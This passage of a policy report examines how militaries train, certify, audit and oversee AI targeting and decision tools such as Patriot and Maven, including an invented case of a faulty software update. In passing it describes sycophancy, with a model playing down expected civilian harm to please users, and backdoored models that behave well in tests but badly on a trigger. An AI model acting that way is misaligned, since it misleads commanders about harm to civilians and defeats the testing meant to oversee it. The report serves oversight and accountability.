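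Conditions also differed, with far more aircraft than missiles in the air. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days of the 2003 war saw nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software had misread one sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would have produced 41 false threats alongside the nine real attacks, which even a very well-trained crew would have found hard to handle.

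The Navy's record does not show that its approach was safer either. When USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner in 1988, its crew, who were also fighting Iranian vessels, reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had shown a civilian one climbing. Nearly 300 people died. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a failure of people taught to be sceptical of the system, but one of their main sources on Navy training is a manual from 1991, which cannot show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned three years earlier. The manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty, but it also tells sailors to assume that a contact is hostile if it gives no correct reply and time is short, so distrust of the machine did not always mean caution about firing.

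### What commanders and technical staff need to know

IAPS recommends training for operators, for the commanders who rely on a tool's output and for the technical staff who maintain it. All three groups would learn the same list of possible failures, but each would use it differently.

Operators have to spot wrong outputs while using the tool. They need to know how to trace a recommendation to its sources, how to reject it, and when to ask for help. They should also recognise sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. IAPS gives the example of a model that plays down expected civilian harm because an accurate figure would complicate the mission.

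Commanders need to know what their orders will make the software do, though they don't need to be able to check every flag. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready status either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Commanders should also practise managing the queue of recommendations. An examiner could double the number of recommendations halfway through an exercise and see whether the commander still allows enough time for each check.

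Technical staff need to recognise corrupted data and hidden faults, including models that behave well in tests but badly when a particular trigger appears. They also need to know how people use the tool in practice. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes another Patriot failure, in which the system tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but did not prioritise it because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. *Machine Failing* traces the accident to this disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors. Training the crews alone would probably not have prevented it, since they had no reason to suspect a fault in the clock of a machine that seemed to be working. A technician who had spent a week with a battery might have prevented it by noticing how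 long the crew left the computer on.

### Existing training programmes

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial imagery and manages the development of Maven's computer-vision models. It has long trained, tested and qualified people to derive precise coordinates from images, because a guided weapon goes to whatever coordinates it is given.

In 2024 the agency started a broader course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training, or GREAT. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*, the developer version opened in April and the user version in May. The course ends with a three-round scenario in which students join a team investigating a faulty model, with a plot twist in each round. At launch, the course was compulsory in the agency's data and digital innovation directorate and optional elsewhere. Officials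 planned to turn it into a formal certification and to accredit other organisations to teach it.

Probasco and colleagues call GREAT an early leader in qualifying users. According to NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the programme covers the law of armed conflict and ways to limit collateral damage, and students sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. The pledge may remind them of their duties, but it is not evidence of skill. Even a good general course can't show that an analyst is competent with one version of a detector in one region, but it would make a sensible first stage before training on a particular tool.

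In NSPM-11, the White House told the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to "develop and implement" a wider programme, the AI for National Security Curriculum, by 3 October 2026. The curriculum is supposed to teach "relevant personnel" to use AI in line with official guidance and to keep up with what the newest systems can and cannot do. It is unclear whether the two officials met the deadline. The memorandum does not require an examination or bar untrained people from using a tool, so the curriculum could raise general knowledge without qualifying anyone.

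Training figures are rare, but Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier AI models, had over 1.2 million users and had delivered training to more than 30,000 people. The number trained equals about 2.5% of the number of users.

Access to the platform grew far faster than the platform's own training. Even if everyone trained was also a user, about 1.17 million users had not taken the training. By then the platform had also deployed over 60,000 AI agents, or about two for each person trained.

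But some of the other 97.5% of users will have taken courses elsewhere, and others may be engineers who know enough to teach them. Users also don't all need the same preparation, since some use the platform's chatbot to search the US Code and others ask it about the law of armed conflict before a strike, which is much riskier. The figure of 30,000 is hard to interpret because Stanley did not say how long the training lasted, what it covered or whether it ended in a test.

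A more useful figure would be the share of people working on targeting who have passed an exam on the tool they use. Stanley gave no such figure for the Maven Smart System and did not mention any courses the services run for its users. Without that figure, Congress can't tell whether the people closest to a strike are the best-prepared users or just the newest.

### Does training reduce automation bias?

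Graves and colleagues tested their Patriot trainer on 20 soldiers, who spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on it. Fifteen of them said their units' training had often or always focused on remembering and understanding procedures, so there was a clear gap to fill. After the session, the soldiers rated their understanding and skills higher in all 11 areas on the questionnaire, but the gains were statistically significant in only six.

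This shows that the soldiers found the trainer useful, but not that they would catch more errors. People can feel more skilled without performing better, and the study had no untrained comparison group. The participants also included none of the commissioned officers who often make firing decisions. The trainer's scores measured how closely each soldier agreed with a panel of experts, and nobody tested the soldiers again weeks later. The study therefore gives no estimate of the effect on automation bias or of how long any benefit lasts.

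The Army's experience after 2003 covers a longer period but does not include a controlled test. According to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added scenarios like the two shootdowns to its training, and taught crews to question the system's identifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and it still moved people on before they became fully proficient. As of 2017, mistakes of the same kind still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they had not practised.

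That pattern suggests that crews learned to handle the cases they had seen more than to doubt the machine in general. Examiners should therefore reserve some types of error for the test. The lack of further Patriot shootdowns in the 2003 war is weak evidence about training, because the Air Force took over permission to fire and Patriot launched no more missiles.

Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but their study did not test a training course. None of this evidence is enough to estimate how much training reduces automation bias or how long the effect lasts.

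A proper trial would not be very difficult. Researchers could train a randomly chosen half of a group of operators, then test everyone on unfamiliar errors immediately afterwards and again after three and six months. If untrained operators accepted 27% of false outputs, as the sonar operators did, each half would need to judge about 140 false outputs in total to give a good chance of detecting a course that halved this rate. The number would be somewhat higher because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Researchers would also have to count the correct outputs that operators rejected, because a course that only made people more suspicious could reduce automation bias and still leave a unit worse off, as the *Vincennes* crew might have been.

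### Poor screens and impossible workloads

Training cannot solve some problems. Kahn and colleagues describe how airline pilots, who are among the most thoroughly trained operators of automated systems, have still failed when a system's design made their job harder. In 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the plane. Rapid alerts had made it very hard to see what was happening, and long reliance on automation may have weakened the pilots' flying skills. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed after Boeing added flight-control software without explaining it well to pilots, who did not react as the company had assumed.

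Hawley has come to doubt that people can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. An Army general described the problem for Patriot crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Few people can stay alert that long when nothing happens, and Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for such a job. Targeting staff may have the opposite problem of too many recommendations, and although training can make an analyst quicker, it won't cut a 20-minute check to 86 seconds.

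This is a strong objection to relying on training as the main safeguard, but only a weak objection to training itself. Hawley still considers a high level of expertise essential to using automated systems safely, and he also calls for a better way of developing that expertise and an acceptance that the system can fail. An untrained crew would do no better than a trained one with a badly designed screen. Training can also begin within weeks of a tool's arrival, while a redesign may take years, though in the meantime a commander can limit the tool to tasks its operators can manage.

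Examinations can also help separate the operator's failures from the tool's. If one analyst misses an outdated record that most others catch, that analyst needs more practice. If most qualified analysts miss it, even with 20 minutes for each flag, the developers should display the record's date next to the target. If analysts catch it at six flags an hour but miss it at 40, the unit needs more reviewers or fewer flags.

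## Recertifying tools and units

Test results show how well a tool and its operators performed on the day of the test. Afterwards, the enemy may change its vehicles, a vendor may update the model, and analysts who passed the exam may move to other posts. Probasco and colleagues therefore propose a certification cycle that covers both the tool's performance and the unit's ability to "faithfully execute a commander's intent" with it.

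A unit can fail either check while passing the other. Suppose a detector raises 100 flags, ten of them wrong, and reviewers accept 27% of the wrong ones, as the sonar operators in the earlier experiment did. On average, 2.7 mistakes get through. That average doubles to 5.4 if snow raises the number of wrong flags to 20, or if an overstretched night shift accepts 54% of the original ten. The remedy for snow is limits on the tool or a better model, while the night shift needs more reviewers or more practice. A commander who sees only how many mistakes get through can't tell which remedy to choose.

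### What should trigger a new check

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. Tradewind's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, quotes this rule. The directive does not apply to decision tools, but the same changes could make a decision tool's old test results misleading.

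The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies to AI-enabled systems in general. It covers operational testing, which means testing in realistic conditions with the people who will use the system. Programme managers must write down which events will trigger more testing after fielding, and plan to measure performance again when the system gains new sensors or data feeds or when the threat changes. The manual leaves the exact criteria to each programme. It excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it does not cover the language models in Maven.

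The toolkit adds changes in people, such as fading skills, misuse and unplanned uses. The following table combines these into recertification triggers for a targeting unit.

| Event | Check on the tool | Check on the unit |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate reaches its end date | Audit recent cases | Run a short exercise with planted errors |
| A developer changes the model | Compare the old and new versions on the same cases | Brief staff on new kinds of error, and test them if the display changes |
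| Someone adds or replaces a data source | Test the whole system with the live feed | Check that analysts know how old and how independent the source is |
| The unit moves to a new theatre | Test on labelled local cases | Run an exercise under the local rules of engagement |
| Staff leave | None | Repeat the exercise when the commander or a quarter of the reviewers have changed |
| An incident occurs | Look for the same fault in similar cases | Replay the case with another shift |

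A change of data source is easy to overlook because the model's version number stays the same. Staff turnover is gradual, so the rules need to state how much of it triggers recertification. If analysts serve evenly staggered three-year postings, a quarter of the team changes every nine months. Certification should also expire on a fixed date, so that changes the other triggers miss are eventually reviewed.

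### The monitoring loop

Between certifications, a unit can watch for problems with a regular audit. For the launcher detector, the software would log the video clip, the model's version and settings, the age of each record it used, and the label and confidence it displayed. The log would also include the analyst's judgement before seeing the label, the final decision, the time it took and the reason for any rejection. Without the entries about the analyst, the unit could not distinguish the snow problem from the night-shift problem. Probasco and colleagues argue that such logging should be routine, since decision tools already store data. Maven, for example, can hold assessments of strike damage.

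Each week, an auditor draws a random sample from the log. The sample should include flags that analysts rejected and clips in which the detector flagged nothing, because a launcher it missed will not appear among its flags. Cases that users complain about are worth studying, but they are a poor guide to the detector's average performance.

Experienced analysts then use later imagery, other sensors or reports from troops to work out what each object was. They don't see the tool's label or the unit's decision until they have finished. They should be allowed to answer "cannot tell", and the auditor should report how often they do.

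The auditor compares the results with two limits that the commander set in advance, one for the tool's error rate and one for the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted. An ordinary sample provides little evidence about the reviewers. If only ten of 100 sampled flags are wrong, the estimate of how often reviewers accept wrong flags is based on just ten cases, so the unit also needs exercises with planted errors.

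When a result crosses a limit, the commander restricts or suspends the tool. The Department of Defense manual requires test organisations to support measures such as automatic alerts and ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. Developers may then retrain the model on local images, or the unit may retrain its analysts. Full use should resume only after the repaired tool passes a test on cases the developers did not use to repair it.

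The manual also requires timely detection of data drift, a change in the inputs that the tool receives. Software can detect within hours that this week's video is snowier than the training images, long before anyone knows what the flagged objects were. Drift is therefore a useful early warning, but it doesn't show that accuracy has fallen. A good decoy may cause no drift alarm, because the enemy built it to look like a launcher.

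The White House's NSPM-11 requires AI for national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An audit of this kind would meet that definition, but the memorandum does not specify how often to monitor or how large a fault should prompt action.

### Why strike results mislead

An auditor can often wait for a clearer photograph of a parked truck, but a strike destroys much of the evidence of what it hit. From above, a burnt-out launcher can look like a burnt-out water tanker, and there may be no friendly troops nearby to check. The enemy may also hide its losses or lie about them.

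These gaps make the error rate look too low if mistakes are harder to confirm than successes. Suppose a unit carries out 1,000 strikes and 100 hit the wrong object, a true error rate of 10%. Assessors can identify what was hit in 60% of the correct strikes, because the missile on a launcher often explodes or leaves distinctive wreckage, but in only 20% of the mistaken ones. They therefore confirm 540 correct strikes and 20 mistakes. The error rate among confirmed cases is 3.6%, and it falls to 2% if the staff count every unresolved strike as correct.

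The bias can also make the error rate look too high. Relatives and journalists may document a strike on a house in detail, while nobody visits a crater in the desert. If assessors resolved 80% of the mistaken strikes and 40% of the correct ones, a true error rate of 10% would appear to be 18%.

Reporting a range would be more honest. In the first example, 440 strikes remain unresolved, so the confirmed cases alone show only that the error rate is between 2% and 46%. Investigators could narrow this range by choosing 50 of the unresolved strikes at random and investigating each one until it is resolved. They would expect to find about nine mistakes, which would suggest an overall rate near 10%.

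Rejected targets create another gap because nobody strikes them and the staff may never learn what they were. If an analyst wrongly rejects a launcher and it fires from another valley the next day, the staff may not connect the launch to the rejected target. Forecasts can be even harder to score. If a tool correctly warns of an attack and the commander reinforces the position, the enemy may call off the attack, and the warning then looks like a false alarm in the record.

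### How many cases an audit needs

Even when auditors know the truth in every case, a small sample proves little. If a tool's true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the exact form of the 3/*n* rule that testers can use before fielding.

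| Independent trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

One error in the sample raises the number of trials needed to show an error rate below 1% from 299 to 473. The trials must also be independent, which video frames often aren't. If 300 frames show only 30 different trucks, with ten nearly identical frames of each, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than 300. Even with no errors, 30 trials show only that the error rate is below about 9.5%. For some tools, no amount of auditing would be enough because there are too few past cases. A few hundred past uprisings, for example, are too few to show that a tool for predicting them misses fewer than one in 1,000.

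Other audits check whether a tool's error rate has risen above the level the unit already accepted. Suppose a detector is normally right in 90% of cases, and an auditor checks 100 cases a week and raises an alarm if fewer than 81 are correct. If accuracy falls to 80%, the expected score is 80, just low enough to trigger the alarm, and the audit detects the fall in about 54% of weeks.

| Weekly sample and alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 90% accuracy | Chance of catching a fall to 80% |
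|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, fewer than 81 correct | 0.2% | 54% |
| 100 cases, fewer than 85 correct | 4% | 87% |
| 400 cases, fewer than 341 correct | 0.1% | Over 99% |

An alarm set at 81 has a 21% chance of missing the fall two weeks in a row and a 10% chance of missing it three in a row. If the unit handles 500 cases a week, each missed week means about 50 more wrong outputs than usual. A smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, would trigger the alarm in only about 11% of weeks.

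Raising the alarm threshold to 85 requires no extra checking but produces about two false alarms a year. That seems acceptable for a tool that proposes strikes. Quadrupling the sample almost eliminates both kinds of mistake, but at 20 minutes a case it would take 133 hours a week, the work of more than three full-time analysts. The unit could also add up results from successive weeks, as factories do in quality control, so that several slightly poor scores together trigger an alarm.

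### When the model changes every month

Weekly results can be added together only while the tool stays the same. The 30-day rule in the January 2026 strategy limits how long a new frontier model takes to arrive and doesn't limit how long it stays in use, but companies release models often. If a new version replaced the old one every month, each version would get four weekly audits, for a total of 400 cases. Even if all 400 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.75%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take 30 weeks of audits with no errors, and by then the unit would be using its seventh or eighth version.

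Newer models are usually better on average, so keeping an old one for its test record could also lead to deaths. But a new version can be better on average and still be worse on one kind of case. For example, it may recognise more launchers but be worse at rejecting decoys, and analysts who learned the old version's weaknesses will look for mistakes in the wrong places.

Testers can check each change much faster by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. The Department of Defense manual calls this differential testing and treats disagreements as signs of a possible fault. Suppose the old and new detectors disagree on 60 of 1,000 clips. Analysts need to review only those 60, which takes 20 hours instead of 333. If the new version is wrong in 40 of them and the old one in 20, the update has probably made the tool worse. This method misses errors that both versions make, and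 it works only if the stored cases still resemble current ones. The manual requires an independent test set that testers never share with developers, and it lists expanding that set over time as an optional part of testing.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, points out a more basic conflict: permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services it examines. In the Army, permission for the main office network does not cover devices in the field, which need a separate assessment. The 30-day rule therefore puts pressure on every check, and retesting after an update is easy to drop because the tool already seems to work.

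#### The vendor-change clause

A unit can retest an updated model only if it knows about the update. In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on. The same clause aims to stop companies and adversaries from disabling or degrading such systems.

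This rule is valuable for recertification because a vendor that hosts a model could otherwise change it overnight without users seeing any difference on screen. But its effect depends on the contracts, and the memorandum does not define "materially". A vendor might regard compressing a model to run on smaller computers as a routine adjustment, although the Pentagon's test manual directs evaluators to consider the effects of compression.

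Under the clause, a contracting officer in Washington could also approve an update without ordering a test or telling the analysts who use the tool. The clause does not cover changes the government makes itself, such as connecting a new database. A simple remedy would be to show the version number on the screen and make the commander's approval lapse when that number changes, as in the sample approval above.

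### Accreditation by the geospatial agency

The closest existing programme to certification of decision tools is Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), a pilot that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) launched in September 2024. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's procedures for developing and testing models.

By May 2026, the agency had opened the process to industry, inviting companies to submit algorithms for a 90-day validation, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. The campaign was due to run until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). It is unclear how many models won accreditation.

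Accrediting a developer's methods suits software that changes often, because a sound testing procedure can carry over from one version to the next. If accreditation applied to a single version, the developer could release two more before a 90-day process finished. But a good procedure can still produce a bad model, so someone also has to test each version. Accreditation also can't show that a detector will work in a particular valley in winter, or that a given unit will use it properly. The agency's campaign covers computer vision, not language models.

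### Certifying the unit

Probasco and colleagues want assessments of units to be "frequent if not continuous" but propose no interval. Armed forces already certify units for other equipment. Patriot crews, for example, face simulated air battles before they deploy. No armed service appears to have published a similar certification cycle for units that use AI decision tools.

A unit certification would test how well people work together, which individual exams can't. Five qualified analysts can still form an unreliable team if nobody tells the next shift about a faulty data source, or if the legal adviser can't be reached at night. Examiners could start a snowstorm in the simulated video and measure how long the unit takes to suspend the detector. They could then check whether the staff can still find launchers by hand, and whether the commander keeps to the review limit when the queue grows.

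The exercise should use the unit's real shifts, including new arrivals. If a unit sends its best analysts to every exercise, the results will show only how good those analysts are.

### Proposals for operational testing

Courtney proposes that certification take longer for riskier tools. Automated checks would clear low-risk office tools in 72 hours. Tools that support missions, such as aids to intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Targeting tools and autonomous weapons would go through full testing under a joint authority. A board with members from each service would run the system, and certification powers would return to the services if the board missed its own deadlines during its first 18 months.

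Part of the delay comes from repeated work. Courtney's example is software that the Air Force has certified for monitoring aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. The services have no common standard for sample sizes, statistical methods or acceptable risk. Shared standards would speed up reviews without removing any tests. Courtney gives no cost estimate, however, and expects the services to resist.

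The proposed tiers would be hard to apply to Maven. A detector that labels trucks for an analyst is an aid to intelligence analysis, which would get 15 days. But it becomes part of a targeting system once its labels are used to build a strike list. Classifying a tool by its most dangerous approved use would close this loophole.

Once tools are fielded, Courtney would require automatic monitoring for drift, quarterly joint test reviews for tools tied to the strategy's priority projects, and yearly updates to the written case that each tool is trustworthy. Automatic monitoring is the most useful for fast-changing models. If versions changed monthly, a quarterly review would examine only every third one.

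Official methods may take longer. Courtney reports that the defence act for fiscal 2026 ordered a team from across the Pentagon to write a common framework for assessing models, due by June 2027. The test methods due under NSPM-11 in October 2026 were also supposed to cover the upkeep of high-security systems in service.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations in a separate report on weapons testing. They include repeated rounds of testing, continuing feedback from users, and digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to the real system. The Pentagon accepted seven recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. Repeated testing and user feedback fit decision tools well. Digital twins are less certain to help, because simulations work best when engineers understand the mechanics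 of what they are simulating. Probasco and colleagues note that engineers have this understanding of missiles and ships, but rarely of social or political behaviour.

### Who would do the testing

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent authority on realistic testing. The services' own test agencies run most trials, while DOT&E sets policy and reviews the agencies' plans and results for programmes on its oversight list. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work the law did not require. The order also cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

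GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the office less able to carry out oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's concern that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls".

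The office's oversight list shrank by 99 programmes after the cuts, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by POGO, which investigates government waste. The list still held 173 programmes when GAO reported in June 2026, according to Legis1. That is almost six programmes for each of the 30 civilian posts, although military staff share the work.

Oversight is thinnest where AI tools are likely to be. The Pentagon's middle-tier acquisition route is for prototypes and equipment that it wants to field quickly. In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier projects. Military Times reports that the office's staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. In fiscal 2024, the office had received $10.6 million specifically to expand its oversight of these projects.

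Other offices are unlikely to make up the difference soon. By February 2026, the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). DOT&E's resources chapter for fiscal 2025 called for recruiting and training more testers in AI and data analytics. The AI test range planned under NSPM-11 depends on funding from Congress.

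The Pentagon says the cuts to the test office will save money, but according to a letter to Hegseth released in August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), it has given no analysis to justify them. The Pentagon is also ending its public reports on weapons testing (Terrill, 2026), which will make it harder for outsiders to judge the effects of the cuts. If a retest finds that an updated targeting tool has become less accurate, the public may never learn of it.

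Auditing fielded tools would be a large job even for a fully staffed office. In *National Security Space Programs* (2026), Markham, the geospatial agency's deputy director, testified that the agency's Maven programme produces millions of detections and incorporates more than 40 tools from the services and commands. The amount of auditing depends heavily on the number of separate tools and places, because each combination needs its own sample. The number of detections hardly affects it, since a random sample of 100 is about as informative about a million cases as about 10,000.

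Auditing 100 cases a week for each of 40 tools in each of five regions would mean checking 20,000 cases a week. At 20 minutes a case, that would take 167 full-time analysts. At one minute a case, which might be enough for a clear image of a tank, it would take about eight. Auditing only ten tools that propose targets, at 20 minutes a case, would still take about 42 analysts, more than all the civilian posts left in the test office. Units and programme offices will therefore have to do most of the checking, but someone outside the unit should at least draw the sample.

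## Responsible AI officers

If units do most of the checking themselves, someone in each unit has to compare the results, notice patterns and tell the people who can fix a fault. Probasco and colleagues would give this job to a responsible AI officer, modelled on the occupational, weapons and test safety officers that many military units already have.

Operators would take questions about the tool to the responsible AI officer, who would also pass on new research and guidance from headquarters. Just as safety officers often make the first report of an accident, the AI officer would report harmful mistakes to what CSET calls "a higher authority".

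The proposal does not specify the officer's rank, whether the job is full-time, or which higher authority receives the reports. It also does not give the officer power to stop a tool. Commanders set the criteria for continued use, so the officer would presumably advise the commander, who would decide.

Responsible AI officers would be much more useful if they could pause the tool. The sample approval lets any analyst on duty suspend the launcher detector, so it would be odd to give the officer less power. Pausing a few tools, such as those that warn of incoming missiles, could be dangerous, and the commander can exempt these in advance.

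The officer would work for the commander but should be able to send reports directly to a specialist at a higher headquarters. Otherwise the commander could hold back a report that made the unit look bad.

The officer also needs to read the tool's logs, including the flags that analysts rejected, and to know when anyone changed the software. For harder questions, the officer would need help from the specialists with whom Probasco and colleagues want commanders to share performance data. This may be difficult. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, in a GAO survey, the Marine Corps said the Pentagon's responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

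### A fault after a software update

An invented case shows what the officer could add. On the evening of 3 March, a contractor updates the platform that runs the launcher detector, changing how the platform compresses drone video before sending it to the detector. The detector is still version 4.2, so the commander's approval does not lapse.

The next day, an analyst rejects three flags because the supposed launchers are water tankers. Three mistakes seem too few to justify suspending the detector, but the analyst mentions them to the responsible AI officer, who opens the log.

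| | 3 March, before the update | 4 March, after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | 60 | 60 |
| Rejected as water tankers | 1 | 11 |
| Rejected for other reasons | 5 | 4 |
| Accepted | 54 | 45 |

Four analysts shared the work on 4 March, so each saw only two or three tankers. The approval requires suspension if analysts reject eight of any 20 consecutive flags, but 15 rejections spread over 60 flags average five in every 20. If nothing had changed between the two days, a split as uneven as one tanker on one day and 11 on the other would occur by chance about four times in 1,000.

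The officer pauses the detector, and the analysts go back to searching the video by hand. The officer then asks them to recheck the 45 flags they accepted. If they accept about 27% of wrong flags, as the sonar operators in the earlier experiment did, they probably accepted about four tankers in addition to the 11 they rejected. The analysts find four. One is already on a list of proposed strikes, and the commander removes it.

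The cause could be a convoy of tankers that entered the district that morning rather than the software. To check, a data scientist at the higher headquarters runs 200 stored clips of tankers through the platform with the old compression and again with the new. The detector labels four clips as launchers with the old compression and 36 with the new, so the update is at fault.

The contractor needs two days to restore the old compression. The commander still wants some warning of launchers and allows the detector back into use for that purpose only. Nobody may use its flags to support a strike until the restored version passes a test on the stored clips. Meanwhile, the officer warns other units that received the same update.

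Only the responsible AI officer has the job of comparing rejections across the unit's shifts. An alert intelligence chief could have done all this without a special title, but the chief has other work. The approval expires on 6 March, so an officer who read the log once a week might have found the pattern only after the operation was over.

### The American posts

The Pentagon has had responsible AI posts for several years, but at a much higher level. In a memorandum of May 2021, the Department of Defense (2021) told the services, the Joint Staff and various Pentagon offices to send colonels, or civilians of equivalent rank, to a Responsible AI Working Council. It also told the council to write an implementation plan, which the department issued in 2022 with 64 lines of effort. The memorandum did not itself create responsible AI leads.

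Under that plan, the department's components (its services, agencies and commands) designated or hired responsible AI leads. Officials told GAO that this was one of the first tasks they completed (*Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026). FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) reports that the leads had six months to report any serious barriers to carrying out the plan, and a year to report best practices, failure modes and ways to reduce risk. A lead at that level could receive reports from unit officers and spot a fault that affects several units, but would be too far away to notice 11 water tankers in one district.

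It is unclear how many of these leads still hold their posts or how much time they spend on them. GAO asked ten components about one AI project each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. But three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and four had not identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten chosen projects can't represent the whole department, which had counted 378 projects by February 2026, but they show that a component can have an oversight body without knowing basic facts about its own project.

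Some of the central staff who should support the leads have left or were never hired. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts in the Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, but officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the seven vacant ones during a restructuring. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. The Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components said that collaboration would have eased problems they had in that period. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting how often it must meet. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing problem.

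The division belongs to the office known until recently as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering. Andrew Mapes, the office's deputy head, said the move had made it more prominent and quicker to act, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The move has not filled the oversight posts, though Mapes may be right about the office's work on adopting AI. Budget documents for fiscal 2026 show that the office also abolished its chief technology officer's post, and DefenseScoop reported an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff. It is unclear how much money remains for the Responsible AI Division.

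In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now names only two leaders and that Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who directs the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source told Vincent that the previous director had left and that several other senior posts were empty. People inside the department can presumably find out more than the public, but a unit officer who finds a fault in Maven still needs to know whom to call.

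The meaning of "responsible AI" has changed too. GAO reports that under the January 2026 strategy, the term includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A responsible AI officer could reasonably be unsure whether the job is to restrict faulty tools or to lift restrictions on useful ones. Commanders who create the post should list its duties in writing.

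### Britain's senior officers

Under JSP 936, each major organisation in British defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 had done so, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

Responsible AI officers make sure that their organisations have suitable training, risk processes and ways to escalate a problem. They submit annual statements backed by evidence that auditors can check. Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence also requires the leaders of medium- and high-risk projects to tell the senior officer about them. When developers hand a tool to an operational organisation, that organisation's senior officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. This duty is useful because information about known weaknesses can easily be lost in a handover.

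The senior officers do not test systems, certify them or direct their use in operations. The ministry calls the role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". JSP 936 also does not make them responsible for deciding when to withdraw a malfunctioning system.

Some organisations have also appointed working-level officers who can take problems to the senior officer. This is close to the CSET proposal, and the ministry calls it "a model for success". But the ministry does not say how many such officers there are or what faults they have found, and its description of their duties repeats CSET's wording almost exactly. Its endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the idea has worked.

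### Can the officer make a difference?

Probasco and colleagues use safety officers as a precedent but do not report whether units that have them suffer fewer accidents. The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 suggests that appointing safety staff is not enough. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven astronauts, because foam had damaged its wing during launch. The investigation board found that safety staff had attended the meetings where managers discussed the foam but had been passive. They depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not carry out their own detailed analyses. The board recommended that NASA's safety office have independent funding and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

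A military unit could easily have the same weaknesses, although one accident can't show how effective safety officers usually are. A captain serving as the responsible AI officer may hesitate to question a popular tool if their career depends on the commander's appraisal. The power to pause the tool would help because the commander would have to overrule the officer openly. The commander should also record the reasons, and the officer should be able to send them to the higher headquarters. If someone there wrote part of the officer's appraisal, the officer would have less to lose by speaking up.

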